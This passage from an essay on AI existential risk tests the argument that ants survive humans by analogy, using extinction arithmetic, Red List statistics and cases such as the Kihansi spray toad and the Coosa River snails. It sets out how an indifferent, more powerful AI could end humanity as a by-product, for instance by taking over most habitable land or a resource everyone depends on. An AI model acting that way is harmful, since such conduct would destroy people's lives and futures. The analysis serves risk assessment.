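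Not everyone will accept this way of judging outcomes. What counts as humanity's potential is a question of values, and someone who cares mainly about the people alive now might gladly settle for a quiet life at the margins. But the comparison with ants makes that life look better than it would be for us. As far as anyone can tell, ants have no aims beyond living and founding more colonies, so a species that can still do this alongside people has lost little except territory. People have plans that go well beyond staying alive, and they could survive but lose the chance to carry out any of them.

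In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, a chapter for a 2026 collection on the ethics of AI, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines that ants have somehow got humans to serve them. He tells the story through seven short memoirs by these humans, and asks what arrangement the ants could count as a success, given the concepts they have. He worries that a superintelligent AI will have options that people can't conceive of and so can't give it sensible instructions about.

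In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters, but they never learn about disease and watch colonies collapse. In the second, they breed anteaters on vast farms because killing them is satisfying. In the third, they understand the fungus that is killing the ants but keep building bridges instead. In the fourth, they are allowed only to give the ants information, and nobody can explain infection to an ant. In the fifth, they are allowed to do only things that ants would recognise, so they steer infected ants away from the nest but cannot develop an antifungal drug, and many colonies collapse.

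Conitzer writes throughout the chapter as if "the ants" had one set of interests. He doesn't separate single ants, colonies and ants as a whole, although the difference keeps coming up in his stories. Sending an infected ant away protects her colony but harms her. Colonies also have rival interests. When Gordon fenced in harvester colonies so that they could not forage, their neighbours' foragers soon moved onto the vacant ground. Humans who helped one colony find more seeds would often be taking them from another. The omission does little harm to Conitzer's own argument, because instructions that fail on every reading fail whichever group "the ants" refers to, but it matters a good deal for judging survival. In the first, third and fifth memoirs, many colonies die and nothing suggests that the ants die out. Someone who measured success by the survival of the species could call all three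 arrangements successful, though Conitzer presents them as failures.

In the sixth memoir, ants are about as safe as a species can be. Humans have filled Mars and other planets with laboratories that work to protect ants from new diseases, meteorites and eventually the ageing sun. But humans consider the anthill sacred and do not allow themselves to alter it or move it into space, so the ants stay on Earth for ever without knowing what a planet is. Conitzer accepts that some readers may find this good enough. He wonders whether the ants might at some level have liked to spread to other worlds, even if their anthills had to be slightly different. On Ord's definition, a comparable future for humanity could count as an existential catastrophe even if every human colony remained intact.

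## Humanity as ants as a whole

If humanity corresponds to the whole ant family, the survival of ants is less comforting than it seems, because a family of about 14,000 species is very hard to destroy completely, even when its members are doing badly.

### The chance of losing every species

A group of *n* species can disappear in two ways over a fixed period, such as five centuries. A shared shock, meaning a single event that destroys all the species together, happens with probability *s*. If there is no shared shock, each species still has probability *q* of dying out from dangers of its own, such as a dam, a disease or a rival from overseas.

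If the species' separate fates are independent, the chance that two particular species both die out is *q* × *q*, and the chance that all *n* do is *q*<sup>*n*</sup>. This route matters only if there was no shared shock, which has probability 1 − *s*. Adding the two routes gives

P(whole group dies out) = *s* + (1 − *s*)*q*<sup>*n*</sup>

For a single species, *n* is 1 and the chance is *s* + (1 − *s*)*q*.

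With 14,000 species and *q* = 0.9, *q*<sup>*n*</sup> is about 10<sup>−641</sup>, so the second route is negligible. The table sets *s* at 1% and varies *q*.

| Separate chance of loss, *q* | Species expected to die out, of 14,000, without a shared shock | Chance that the whole family dies out | Chance that one given species dies out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 14 | 1% | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 1,400 | 1% | 10.9% |
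| 0.5 | 7,000 | 1% | 50.5% |
| 0.9 | 12,600 | 1% | 90.1% |
| 0.9999 | 13,999 | 25% | 99.99% |

In the first four rows, the family's chance of dying out stays at 1%, while the number of species lost rises from 14 to 12,600. The family's risk rises noticeably only when *q* is so close to 1 that hardly any species is likely to survive. A single species' risk, by contrast, rises almost in step with *q*.

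The figure of 10<sup>−641</sup> is unrealistically low because it assumes the species' fates are completely independent. Species that live in the same forest tend to disappear when the forest does. If the 14,000 species fell into 100 blocks, and all the species in a block lived or died together, the chance of losing every block at *q* = 0.9 would be 0.9<sup>100</sup>, or about 1 in 38,000. With only 20 blocks, it would be 12%. A large family is therefore safe only if its species are spread over many places and ways of life, as ants are.

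### What the family's survival is evidence of

Suppose two people agree that *s* is 1% but disagree about *q*. One thinks human activity gives each ant species a 0.001 chance of dying out, and the other thinks the chance is 0.9. Both put the family's chance of survival at 99%, and their forecasts differ only after more than 600 decimal places. The family's survival therefore gives neither of them a reason to change their mind about *q*, even though a single species' prospects depend on it.

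The family's survival is some evidence about *s*, the chance of a shared shock. Someone who put *s* at 50% gave the family a 50% chance of surviving, while someone who put it at 1% gave it 99%. Its survival modestly favours the second estimate, by about two to one. The evidence is weaker still if people picked ants as their example because ants had survived.

In 1979 the palaeontologist David Raup used this kind of arithmetic to estimate how many species died out in the mass extinction at the end of the Permian period, some 252 million years ago. Palaeontologists can't count the lost species directly because they find fossils of only a small fraction of past species, but they have a much better record of families. About half of the families of marine animals disappeared. Raup calculated what share of species would have to die out, if extinction were random, to remove that many families, and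 concluded that it could have been as high as 96%.

Raup's estimate is so high because a family disappears only when its last species does. If 96% of species die at random, a family with one species has a 96% chance of disappearing, a family with 17 species has a 50% chance, and a family with 100 species has a chance of less than 2%. Raup could estimate species losses from family losses because he had hundreds of families, many of them small. Someone who looks only at ants has one enormous family, which would almost certainly survive even if nearly all its species died.

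Raup knew that extinctions might not be random. If they cluster in certain families, fewer species have to die out to remove the same number of families. In 2016 the palaeontologist Steven Stanley corrected for clustering, among other things, and lowered the estimate to about 81% of marine species. Even at that level, most marine species would have died out while about half of the families survived.

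### Ants on the Red List

The number of ant species that have died out would help to estimate *q*. If people had checked all 14,000 species and found 140 extinct, *q* would be about 1% over the period, apart from any shared shock.

Nobody has assessed the extinction risk of more than a small fraction of ant species. AntWiki's *Conservation status* counts 141 ant species on the IUCN Red List, about 1% of the 14,578 living species and subspecies it recognises. IUCN (2023) reported that its 14-member Ant Specialist Group aimed to assess 50 more species by 2025 and reassess 50 already on the list. The group had assessed or was reviewing 29 species, 21 of them in the genus *Linepithema*. Meeting the target would bring the total to fewer than 200.

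The species on the list are also not typical ants. Many are social parasites, which depend on the colonies of other ants. A queen may enter another colony's nest, where the workers raise her young, or her own workers may raid other nests for brood to raise as helpers. *Further records of social parasitic ants in Europe* found that 17 of the 18 Bulgarian ants on the Red List were social parasites of some kind. It explains that many such ants are listed because they depend on a host and have small ranges. According to *Novel Worker‐Like Behavior Observed in Gynes of the Social Parasite Tetramorium microgyna*, there are 401 known social parasites worldwide, which is under 3% of ant species.

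An earlier *Catalogue of the ants (Hymenoptera, Formicidae) of Bulgaria* explains why seven species were classed as Vulnerable, the lowest of the three threatened categories. Five qualified because they occupied a very small area, typically less than 100 square kilometres, or very few places. The other two qualified because assessors expected or suspected a decline of at least 20% within ten years or three generations. AntWiki's *Category:IUCN Red List vulnerable species* contains 129 ant species, about nine-tenths of those on the Red List. The specialists started with species they were worried about, so this proportion can't be applied to ants in general.

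There appears to be no documented case of an ant species going extinct since 1500. The 904 entries in AntWiki's *Category:Extinct species* are fossil species. But few people have been in a position to notice a recent extinction, even in countries with many naturalists. *Challenges and a call to action for protecting European red wood ants* found in 2021 that the European Red List did not include ants. Ireland had no red list covering ants, although all of its red wood ants needed local protection.

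Suppose the roughly 140 assessed species were a random sample and none has died out. If a share *q* of all ant species had been lost, the chance of finding no losses in the sample would be (1 − *q*)<sup>140</sup>. This falls to 5% when *q* is 2.1%, so a larger loss would be unlikely. But 2.1% of 14,000 species is about 300, so even a random sample of this size could easily include none of a hundred lost species.

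Even that limit is unreliable, because the sample is not random. Rare parasites are probably more likely to die out than ordinary ants, so finding them all alive would be better news than finding 140 common species alive. But specialists usually assess species that somebody has found recently enough to study, and a sample of species already known to be alive would contain no extinct ones, however many others had disappeared.

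### Counting lost species and genera

The ant record is so thin that the best available guide is the record for animals and plants in general. In *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated* (2025), the evolutionary ecologists John Wiens and Kristen Saban used that record to study how often whole genera had disappeared. They took the IUCN Red List as of June 2024, which covered 163,022 species in 22,760 genera, and picked out the genera in which every assessed species was extinct or survived only in captivity or cultivation. They then looked up each genus in the Catalogue of Life, a database of described species, and dropped it if it had living members that the IUCN had never assessed.

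They found that 102 genera had died out since 1500, 90 of animals and 12 of plants, or 0.45% of the assessed genera. The ten families that had died out were all mammals or birds, five of each. Two orders, the next level up, had also died out, both of birds. Of the 3,482 arthropod genera with at least one assessed species, 11 were extinct, or 0.32%. Among insects alone, 4 of 2,532 were extinct, or 0.16%.

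At least 79 of the 102 lost genera, or 77%, had only one species, so the extinction of that species ended the genus. Another 20 had between 2 and 21 species, and the number in the remaining three was unclear.

In the same Red List data, 989 of the 163,022 assessed species, or 0.6%, had gone extinct in about five centuries. Birds and mammals, which assessors have covered almost completely, each lost roughly 1.5% of their species.

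Readers can easily get a much lower rate from press accounts of Wiens and Saban's companion study of 912 extinct species, published later in 2025. Stolte (2025), in the University of Arizona release *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups*, wrote that the analysis included data from almost 2 million species. Dividing 912 by 2 million gives 0.05%. But the IUCN had assessed only 163,000 of those species, and 912 out of 163,000 is 0.56%. Mongabay's *A slowdown, not salvation* (2025) called all of the nearly 2 million species "assessed", but later said that only about 7.5% of known species had been.

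The lower figure counts every unassessed species as a survivor, so almost all ants would count as survivors whatever had happened to them. The 0.56% figure is fairer and is close to the 0.6% from the study of genera, though it assumes that unassessed species have fared about as well as assessed ones.

### The case for a mass extinction

Two other ecologists, Ceballos and Ehrlich, had described losses of this kind as a catastrophe. In *Mutilation of the tree of life via mass extinction of animal genera* (2023), they examined about 5,400 genera of mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians and counted 73 as extinct since 1500, including some that the IUCN lists only as possibly extinct.

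Ceballos and Ehrlich compared the loss of genera since 1500 with the background rate, the pace at which genera disappeared before people had much influence. The estimate for mammals over the last million years is 0.75 genera per century for every 10,000 genera. For 5,418 genera, that is 0.4 per century, or about two since 1500. The actual loss was about 35 times as high, and would have taken some 18,000 years at the background rate. If all the genera they count as endangered disappeared by 2100, the losses since 1800 would be 354 times the background level. They concluded that a sixth mass extinction was under way, that it was accelerating, and that it threatened civilisation.

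Wiens and Saban wrote their paper partly in reply to Ceballos and Ehrlich. They objected that the four groups contain less than 2% of known species and that most of the losses were of birds and mammals. Genera of fish, amphibians, insects and plants had disappeared much less often. They also disputed the acceleration, because Ceballos and Ehrlich had plotted the running total of lost genera, which can only go up. When Wiens and Saban counted losses by decade, the worst decades were the 1870s, 1890s and 1900s, and the pace had fallen since. Those three decades remained the worst even when the count included possibly extinct genera.

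Another objection to the factor of 35 was that extinction rates measured over a few centuries can be much higher than rates measured over millions of years, because extinctions come in bursts and a long average includes the quiet stretches between them. Wiens and Saban preferred to compare the total share lost. The five recognised mass extinctions each removed at least 75% of species, while birds and mammals have lost less than 2% of their genera in 500 years.

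In Science News' *A sixth mass extinction?*, Ceballos called the disagreement largely semantic. Ehrlich argued that counting extinct species "doesn't mean a damn thing" if all the insects disappear except for a small population of each species. Wiens agreed that the danger was growing, and thought it likely that climate change could remove 30 or 40 percent of all species within the next hundred years.

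Ceballos and Ehrlich are closer to Wiens and Saban on the facts than their papers' titles suggest. For the groups that Ceballos and Ehrlich studied, Wiens and Saban found 62 extinct genera instead of 73, and either number is little more than 1% of the total. An estimate of *q* over the past five centuries depends on that share, which is low, since 35 times a tiny rate can still be a low rate. But a low total over the past 500 years doesn't guarantee a low total over the next 500, and Wiens is nearly as worried about the pace of future losses as Ceballos and Ehrlich are.

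Ehrlich's point also applies to the argument that ants survive. A species counts as surviving whether it has a billion colonies or five, so declines like those among Fiji's native ants do not change the number of surviving species. *High levels of species' extirpation in an urban environment*, which covers Berlin since 1700, shows that many species can disappear from one city without any change in the world total. Of the 9,052 native species of plants, animals and fungi on Berlin's red lists, 1,433 (16%) had died out there, but none of those was extinct worldwide.

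### Losses that come together

Ceballos and Ehrlich's figures can be used to check the formula's assumption of independence. Of the genera they counted, 1,830 (34%) had a single species, and these accounted for 55 of the 73 genera lost. About 3% of single-species genera therefore disappeared, compared with 0.5% of the rest (18 out of roughly 3,590), so genera with two or more species were lost at about one-sixth the rate.

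That is a real advantage, but it is much smaller than it would be if species died out independently. If each species independently had a 3% chance of dying out, a genus of two would have a 0.03 × 0.03, or 0.09%, chance of disappearing. Even if all 3,590 of the larger genera had only two species, about three of them should have been lost. In fact 18 were, and many genera have far more than two species. One of the lost genera in Wiens and Saban's data may have had as many as 21. With independent 3% risks, the chance of losing all 21 would be about 10<sup>−32</sup>.

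Related species often die out together because they live in the same place and have the same weaknesses. *Global Patterns and Drivers of Avian Extinctions* found that parrots, rails, finches and pigeons made up a disproportionate share, 36.9%, of the bird species and subspecies lost since 1500. Wiens and Saban cite earlier research on birds and mammals which found that more genera had gone extinct than if the same number of species had died out at random.

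Islands explain much of the pattern. They were home to 76% of the lost genera and to all the lost families and orders, including the elephant birds of Madagascar, the moas of New Zealand and the moho honeyeaters of Hawaii. When people arrived with rats, pigs or goats, a family that lived only on one island group was exposed all at once. Ants live on nearly all land, so the same event could destroy some ant species but could not come close to destroying the family.

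The value of *s* therefore depends on how widely a group is spread as well as what happens to it. Human activity has been a shared shock for many small groups, but not yet for ants as a whole.

Fossils show that the ant family survived even though many of its early branches died out. The first known ants lived about 100 million years ago. *Fossil ants* (Barden, 2017) reports that only two species from the period between roughly 100 and 78 million years ago definitely belong to subfamilies that still exist. A surprising variety of social ants from older branches lived alongside them, but none of those branches survived past the extinction that ended the age of the dinosaurs 66 million years ago. *Relictual ant lineages* (2016) used mathematical models to study ancient branches of the ant family that have very few species today. If species form and die out at constant rates, such a branch is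 very unlikely to stay small for long, because it will usually either die out or grow much larger.

### How reassuring the species record is

Someone who likes the ants-survive argument can accept all this and improve the argument by using the share of species that have died out instead of the survival of the whole family. People have cleared forests, drained marshes and carried rats around the world, yet only about 0.6% of assessed species are known to have died out since 1500. If humanity faced an AI with the same chances as a typical species living beside people, its risk over a similar period would be about 1 in 165. The figure for insect genera is even lower.

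This version is worth taking seriously because, unlike the family's survival, the result would have been very different if *q* had been 0.9. It also suggests that a much stronger species can do enormous damage for centuries without exterminating most of the others. The 3% lost among single-species genera may be a closer comparison for humans, who are the only living species of *Homo*, and that is still only about 1 in 33. But all these figures come from an incomplete record of one period.

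One reason to doubt them is that a species can disappear before anyone describes it. Wiens and Saban compared the date each lost genus was last recorded with the date scientists first described one of its species. In 33 genera, the last record came before the description, by about 165 years on average. Naturalists knew these animals and plants only from remains or old specimens. Small insects leave fewer traces than giant birds, so people have probably missed many of their extinctions.

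The size of the gap is hard to judge. The IUCN has assessed species in only 2,532 of 89,311 insect genera. If the rest had the same loss rate of 0.16%, about 139 more insect genera would be extinct. Wiens and Saban think this is probably too many, because assessors seem to seek out insects that have died out. In 32 insect genera, they had assessed only extinct species, even though other species in those genera, sometimes hundreds, were still alive. This bias would make the recorded rate too high, but species that died out before anyone described them would make it too low, and there is no good way to tell which error is larger for ants.

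Extinction can also come long after the damage that causes it. At the rates used earlier in the Levins model, a species that permanently loses 90% of its sites dies out, but very slowly. Colonies occupy 90% of the remaining sites at first, and about one in six a century later. An assessor who visited then would correctly record the species as alive, although it could not recover unless somebody restored its habitat.

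*Anthropocene Imperilment of Ancient Diversity and Evolutionary Potential in Terrestrial Vertebrates* estimated how much loss of this kind may still come. Its models used the present threats to 33,281 species of land vertebrates, along with their ancestry and ecology. They projected that, without intervention, existing threats would eliminate about 5,000 of these species, or 15%, within the next 500 years. Such projections depend heavily on how researchers convert a threat category into a probability of extinction, but 15% is about ten times the share of birds and mammals lost in the last 500 years.

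The past five centuries may also be a poor sample of what a stronger species can do. Most of the recorded extinctions were on islands, where invasive animals were the leading cause. The main threat now is the destruction of habitat on continents, where most species live. In Stolte's account, Saban calls past extinctions "weak and unreliable predictors" of any group's risk today. Extinctions may have slowed recently partly because the most vulnerable species were already gone and partly because people worked to save others. Neither factor would help humanity much if an AI began using land in a new way and had no interest in conservation.

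If Wiens is right about climate change, *q* could reach 0.3 or 0.4 within a century, more than fifty times the recorded loss since 1500. The formula would still put the ant family's chance of dying out at almost exactly *s*. Thousands of ant species could disappear, and people could still say that ants had survived.

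## Humanity as a species confined to a small area

A single species doesn't have the ant family's reserve of thousands of related species. Work that has nothing to do with it can wipe it out, without anyone hunting down its members, if that work covers the species' whole range. Hawking's reservoir would wipe out any species of ant that lived only in the flooded valley. Something similar has happened to a species of toad.

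### A toad below a hydroelectric dam

Scientists discovered the thumbnail-sized Kihansi spray toad in 1996 in Tanzania's Kihansi Gorge, where it lived in meadows that waterfalls kept constantly wet with spray. *Researchers help 'extinct in the wild' toad return home* (Gavrilles, 2012) gives its habitat as five acres (about two hectares), which was the smallest known range of any vertebrate. The toad was common there, and *Monitoring the Prevalence and Distribution of Chytrid Fungus* (Mtui, Haule and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of 20,163 toads.

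In 1999 a hydroelectric dam upstream, which came to supply about a third of Tanzania's electricity, began to divert the river. The average flow through the gorge fell from 16 cubic metres a second to 2, and the spray meadows dried out. By mid-2001 fewer than 1,500 toads remained. Four of the gorge's five spray wetlands depended on the same river, so the diversion changed almost all of the toad's range, even though no reservoir flooded it as one floods the ants in Hawking's example. A project can therefore affect land well beyond the ground it occupies.

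To save the species, Tanzania's government and its conservation partners sent about 500 toads to the Bronx and Toledo zoos in the United States in November 2000, and installed sprinklers to replace the lost spray. The sprinklers took nine months to start working, according to CPSG's *Kihansi Spray Toad*, an account by a conservation planning group that later worked on the toad's return. By then the spray zone had dried out. The toads recovered anyway, and by June 2003 there were 18,000 to 20,000 of them, depending on the account. Then nearly all of them died within months. The last sighting in the wild was in 2004, and in 2009 the IUCN declared the species extinct in the wild.

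The toads had been killed by a fungus that infects the skin of amphibians and that the international amphibian trade has helped spread around the world. In *Archival mitogenomes identify invasion by the Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis CAPE lineage*, Sewell, van Dorp and colleagues (2024) recovered the fungus's DNA from two toads that had died in 2003. They traced it to a lineage that probably reached southern Africa between 1944 and 2003. Earlier tests on 107 amphibians collected between 1998 and 2002 had found no trace of the fungus. Sewell and colleagues conclude that the dam caused the first crash and the fungus caused the second.

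So the dam did not wipe out the wild toads by itself, although The Conversation implied that it did when it reported their return in 2012. It is unclear how much the dam contributed. Sewell and colleagues suggest that other amphibians tolerate the fungus when their surroundings are stable, which would make the dam partly responsible for the second crash too. But Mtui and colleagues found three other species carrying the fungus in the same altered gorge without any sign of illness, so the toad seems to be unusually vulnerable to it. Whatever the causes, the toads lived only in this gorge, so a single outbreak reached every wild toad in the world.

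By 2009 there were more than 5,000 toads in captivity. On 30 October 2012 biologists released 2,500 in the gorge, the first time anyone had returned an amphibian species to the wild after it had gone extinct there. Conservationists released about 24,000 over about a decade, but few survived. In February 2022 they put 1,000 toads in ten mesh cages in one wetland and gave most of them extra food, to find out whether the earlier ones had starved. Within six months 98% were dead, with or without the extra food, and all three batches of carcasses that Mtui and colleagues tested carried the fungus. Under IUCN's Red List guidelines (2024), captive animals do not count as a wild population. Released ones count only if they sustain themselves, have produced viable young and have been there for at least five years.

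The toad still exists because some people cared about it. The AI in the ants-survive argument is indifferent, and an equally indifferent dam builder would not have installed sprinklers or sent toads to a zoo.

### How much several sites help

The toad would have been safer if it had lived in more gorges. Suppose that building work destroys a share *f* of the sites in a region at random, and that a species lives on *k* of them. The work destroys all *k* sites with probability *f*<sup>*k*</sup>, by the same arithmetic as for a family that loses all its species. If *f* is 0.3, a species with one site has a 30% chance of disappearing, and a species with five sites has a 0.24% chance.

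| Share of sites destroyed, *f* | 1 site | 2 sites | 5 sites | 20 sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 1% | 0.001% | practically 0 |
| 0.3 | 30% | 9% | 0.24% | practically 0 |
| 0.6 | 60% | 36% | 7.8% | 0.004% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 81% | 59% | 12% |

If a region had 1,000 species with one site each and 1,000 with five sites each, building on 30% of the sites would wipe out about 300 of the one-site species and two or three of the others, even if the builders did not know that any of these species existed.

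The formula again assumes independence, but real projects take whole areas at once. Five ant nests in one valley all drown under the same reservoir, so the risk of losing all five is 30%, the same as for a single nest. Suppose instead that there is only a 10% chance that all five sites lie within one project's area, and so survive or are lost together, and a 90% chance that their fates are independent. The risk of losing all five is then 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.0024, or 3.2%, about 13 times the figure from the formula. Adding sites hardly lowers this risk, which is still 3% with 50 sites and the same 10% chance of a shared fate.

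The risk to a species rises when its nests lie closer together than the width of a typical building project, because one project can then destroy several of them. If builders picked small plots one at a time at random, five neighbouring nests would be as safe as five distant ones.

Builders also choose land for particular features. Dam engineers look for fast rivers in steep valleys, so a set of dams might flood 1% of a region's land but 80% of its rapids. For a snail that lives only in rapids, *f* is then 0.8, and even with five separate sites it has a 33% chance of disappearing. Using the 1% figure for all land would put that chance at one in ten billion.

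Keith, Akçakaya and Murray (2018), in *Scaling range sizes to threats for robust predictions of risks to biodiversity*, used a computer model to study how a species' range and a threat's footprint affect extinction risk. They drew maps of six kinds of range, from a single patch, such as a lake or mountain top, to a few scattered points. They placed between 1 and 100 circular threats at random on each map, with circles covering from about 0.5% to about half of the map. A threat removed the species wherever it landed, and the species never recolonised that ground. They measured extinction risk as the share of 2,000 runs in which the circles covered the entire range.

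To find out how finely to measure a range when predicting this risk, the team laid grids over the maps and counted the squares that the species occupied. The predictions were best when each square covered between 10% and 100% of the area of the largest plausible threat, and very fine grids did worse. A fine grid may count a hundred separate patches that one fire would burn. Counting a species' independent sites therefore requires knowing the size of the threat. A town is a separate site if the threat is a reservoir, but not if the threat covers the whole country.

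In an earlier modelling paper, *The use of range size to assess risks to biodiversity*, Murray, Keith and colleagues (2017) exposed 1,350 simulated ranges to four types of threat. The risk of total loss rose rapidly as the range shrank. When damage spread inward from the edges, total area was a poorer guide to that risk and the size of the unbroken patches mattered more, because a range in small pieces has more edge for the same area.

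### The snails of the Coosa River

River animals are especially exposed to clustered destruction because their sites lie along a line that engineers can dam from end to end. A snail species that lives along 60 kilometres of river is safe from any single 50-kilometre reservoir, since part of its range must lie outside. Six such reservoirs in a row cover 300 kilometres, which can easily include the snail's whole range.

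Between 1914 and 1966, six major dams were built on the Coosa River in Alabama for electricity and navigation. According to Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Tulotoma Snail*, they submerged the river's shoals, the shallow, fast-flowing stretches that some of its snails needed. Smithsonian Magazine reports that 34 snail species, half of all those in the river, were lost between 1914 and 1964, and that many experts consider this the largest recent extinction event of any kind in the United States. The genus *Gyrotoma* lived mainly on the Coosa's shoals, and biologists presume that all six of its species are extinct.

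Biologists later found some of the missing snails alive. They had declared the tulotoma probably extinct in 1976, but a survey in 1988 and 1989 found it in the Coosa below one of the dams and in four tributaries, according to Encyclopedia of Alabama. The IUCN declared the wicker ancylid limpet, also a snail, extinct in 2000, but researchers later found it in Choccolocco Creek, a tributary of the Coosa, after more than 60 years without a sighting. ENN's *Three Snails Thought Extinct Discovered* reports that a state biologist found two more, the cobble elimia and the nodulose Coosa River snail, while diving in the Coosa. It is unclear how many of these four are included in the count of 34. If all of them are, 30 species are still missing.

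The tulotoma and the limpet had survived mostly in side streams, which the reservoirs on the main river had not turned into lakes. Outdoor Alabama's *Alabama Pebblesnails* lists the umbilicate pebblesnail, which lived only in the Coosa, as extinct. People also thought that its close relative, the Cahaba pebblesnail, had died out, until a researcher found it in the Cahaba River.

Some species with larger ranges have survived after human activity took most of that range. The painted rocksnail has disappeared from 90% of its range, and dams have been its biggest historical threat, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Wildlife biologists are surprised by what they find in Alabama creeks* (2021). The interrupted rocksnail once lived along hundreds of miles of the Coosa system and now survives in a short stretch of one river in Georgia, according to WABE's *Rare snail slowly crawls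 back from near extinction along northwest Georgia river*. Both species remain in danger.

### When a small range counts as a danger

Conservationists use range to spot species in danger even when nobody has counted them. This is the purpose of criterion B of the IUCN Red List, which Akçakaya, Milner-Gulland and colleagues (2026), in *Three decades of classifying threatened species*, describe as the most widely used of its five criteria. IUCN's *Summary of the Five Criteria (A-E)* sets these thresholds:

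| | Critically Endangered | Endangered | Vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extent of occurrence | under 100 km² | under 5,000 km² | under 20,000 km² |
| Area of occupancy | under 10 km² | under 500 km² | under 2,000 km² |
| Number of locations | 1 | 5 or fewer | 10 or fewer |

The extent of occurrence is the area inside the tightest outline, with no inward bends, that encloses every place where the species lives, including any empty ground in between. The area of occupancy is the total area of the grid squares that the species occupies. These squares are normally 2 kilometres wide, so a species below the strictest threshold occupies at most two of them. A location is an area in which a single event could quickly affect every member of the species there. Five ponds below one dam are one location if the dam is the main threat. The number of locations is therefore close to *k* in the formula,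 because places that share a main threat already count as one.

To qualify, a species must fall below the threshold for extent or for area and also meet at least two of three further conditions: severe fragmentation or few locations, a continuing decline, and extreme fluctuations in range or numbers. A snail that had lived on one small island for thousands of years, in steady numbers, would not qualify. It could still count as Vulnerable under a separate rule, typically for species that occupy less than 20 square kilometres or no more than five locations, if a plausible threat could very quickly make it extinct or nearly extinct. The spray toad was in that position before the dam was built.

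There is some evidence that the Red List criteria can be used to distinguish species that will go extinct from those that will survive. Akçakaya and colleagues describe a test in which assessors classified pairs of related species, one extinct and one still alive, using information from before the extinction. The assessors placed the extinct species in high-threat categories and the survivors in low ones, although they often interpreted the same evidence differently.

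The IUCN guidelines exclude humans and groups above the species level from assessment, so the Red List has no category for humanity or the ant family.

### How much ground an ant species has

Some ant species live across continents and others on one mountain, but for many species nobody knows the range. Kass and colleagues mapped 14,328 species using nearly 1.5 million records of where people had found them. For 7,606 species with at least five known sites, they used a model to estimate which parts of the known range had a suitable climate. For another 1,554, they drew an outline around the sites. The remaining 5,168 species, or 36%, had only one or two known sites, so the team drew a circle of 30-kilometre radius around each site.

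One such circle covers about 2,800 square kilometres, which is below the Endangered threshold for extent of occurrence. But the researchers chose that size to allow for uncertainty about where the sites were, so it doesn't show that a third of all ants have dangerously small ranges.

An ant species with few records may still have a large range. Suppose an ant lives throughout a large forest but turns up on only one collecting trip in 50. After 50 trips, it will more likely than not have just one or two sites on record. Such gaps are common because the records come from 47,385 map squares about 20 kilometres wide, or roughly an eighth of the world's land. Kass and colleagues also modelled what the map would look like if scientists had searched everywhere as thoroughly as in the best-studied places. About a third of the area that now stands out for its small-ranged ants no longer did so in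 the model.

The gaps can also hide species whose ranges really are small. The same model suggests that many such ants are still undiscovered in places like New Guinea and the Western Ghats of India. The number of ant species that a single large project could wipe out is therefore unknown.

### Fiji's ants

Fiji has 88 ant species that live nowhere else. Its islands have about 18,000 square kilometres of land, so none of these species can have a large range. Nobody monitored them in past centuries, but Liu, Sarnat and colleagues reconstructed their history from DNA in *Genomic signatures indicate biodiversity loss in an endemic island ant fauna* (2025). The team sequenced more than 4,100 museum specimens from 144 species, according to Mongabay.

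The method works because a population's size affects its genes. Any two copies of a stretch of DNA descend from a single copy in some common ancestor. That ancestor is usually more recent in a small population than in a large one, because fewer parents supplied the genes, so the two copies have had less time to become different. Different stretches of DNA trace back to ancestors at different dates, which gives a rough history of how many individuals were breeding. Workers rarely breed, so the result reflects the number of colonies better than the number of workers. It is still an inference from a model, and when a population breaks up into isolated groups, its DNA can look as if the population had changed size.

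Liu and colleagues found that 79% of the 88 endemic species were in decline. The declines began after people first reached Fiji some 3,000 years ago and accelerated in the last 300 years, while species that had arrived recently were spreading. Endemic species that cope badly with disturbed habitat suffered most. The University of Maryland's *New Study Shows Island Ant Communities in Sharp Decline* (2025) notes that the faster losses came in a period of European contact, global trade and modern farming. The researchers cannot pinpoint the cause, though Evan Economo, a senior author, thinks ants from overseas are probably partly to blame.

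The 79% figure is the share of species that are declining, not the share of ants that have died, and a declining species can still have a great many colonies. The study could not count extinctions because it used recently collected specimens. A population can also shrink enormously without dying out. *Genomics Reveal Population Crash and Range Contraction in Elusive Fijian Hylaeus Bees* applied a similar method to one of Fiji's surviving native bees. It estimated that the bee's effective population, which is roughly the number that breed, has fallen by about 99% since European colonisation, with estimates from 82% to 99.9%.

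Fiji has had ants throughout these 3,000 years and still has plenty because new species have arrived, but most of its endemic species are in decline.

### What a wider range changes

Unlike Hawking's example, the toad and the Coosa snails are cases in which human activity wiped out whole species, at least in the wild, as a by-product. A stronger party can therefore end a species without setting out to exterminate it.

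These cases don't show whether the same could happen to a widespread species, because the toad had only two hectares and the lost snails lived in one river system. People also remember them because they ended badly, so they don't show how often a dam wipes out a species. If a species has 50 sites that share no risks, the formula gives it an even chance of disappearing only when the work destroys 98.6% of all sites.

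Less destruction may be enough in practice, since the species in the Levins model died out after permanently losing 90% of its sites. But 90% is far more than one dam or plantation could take from a species that lives across a continent. To wipe out humans in this way, an AI's projects would have to take over most of the habitable land, since humans live on every continent, or change something that people everywhere depend on, as the toads depended on one river.

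## Humanity as one widespread, connected species

More than 8 billion people live on Earth, on every continent, although those in Antarctica depend on supplies from elsewhere. People eat many kinds of plants and animals. Clothes, houses and stored food let them live in deserts, rainforests, high mountains and the Arctic. A large range, a large population and a varied diet tend to protect mammals from extinction, according to *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019). But humans also have large bodies and long generations, which are sometimes associated with a higher risk.

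Humanity resembles a widespread ant species in its range. The Argentine ant, for example, has travelled with human trade from South America to every other continent except Antarctica. But we are the only surviving human species. The Neanderthals died out about 40,000 years ago, and no other living species can interbreed with us.

People are also unusually alike genetically. The genomes of any two people differ at roughly one position in a thousand. Chimpanzees are far less numerous but vary more, and some chimpanzee populations within central Africa differ more from each other than people on different continents do. Low diversity matters mainly for disease, because a varied population is more likely to include individuals who can resist a new infection. Diversity would do little to protect people from a flood or a famine. Although human diversity is low overall, the genes that help the body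 recognise infections vary a great deal from person to person.

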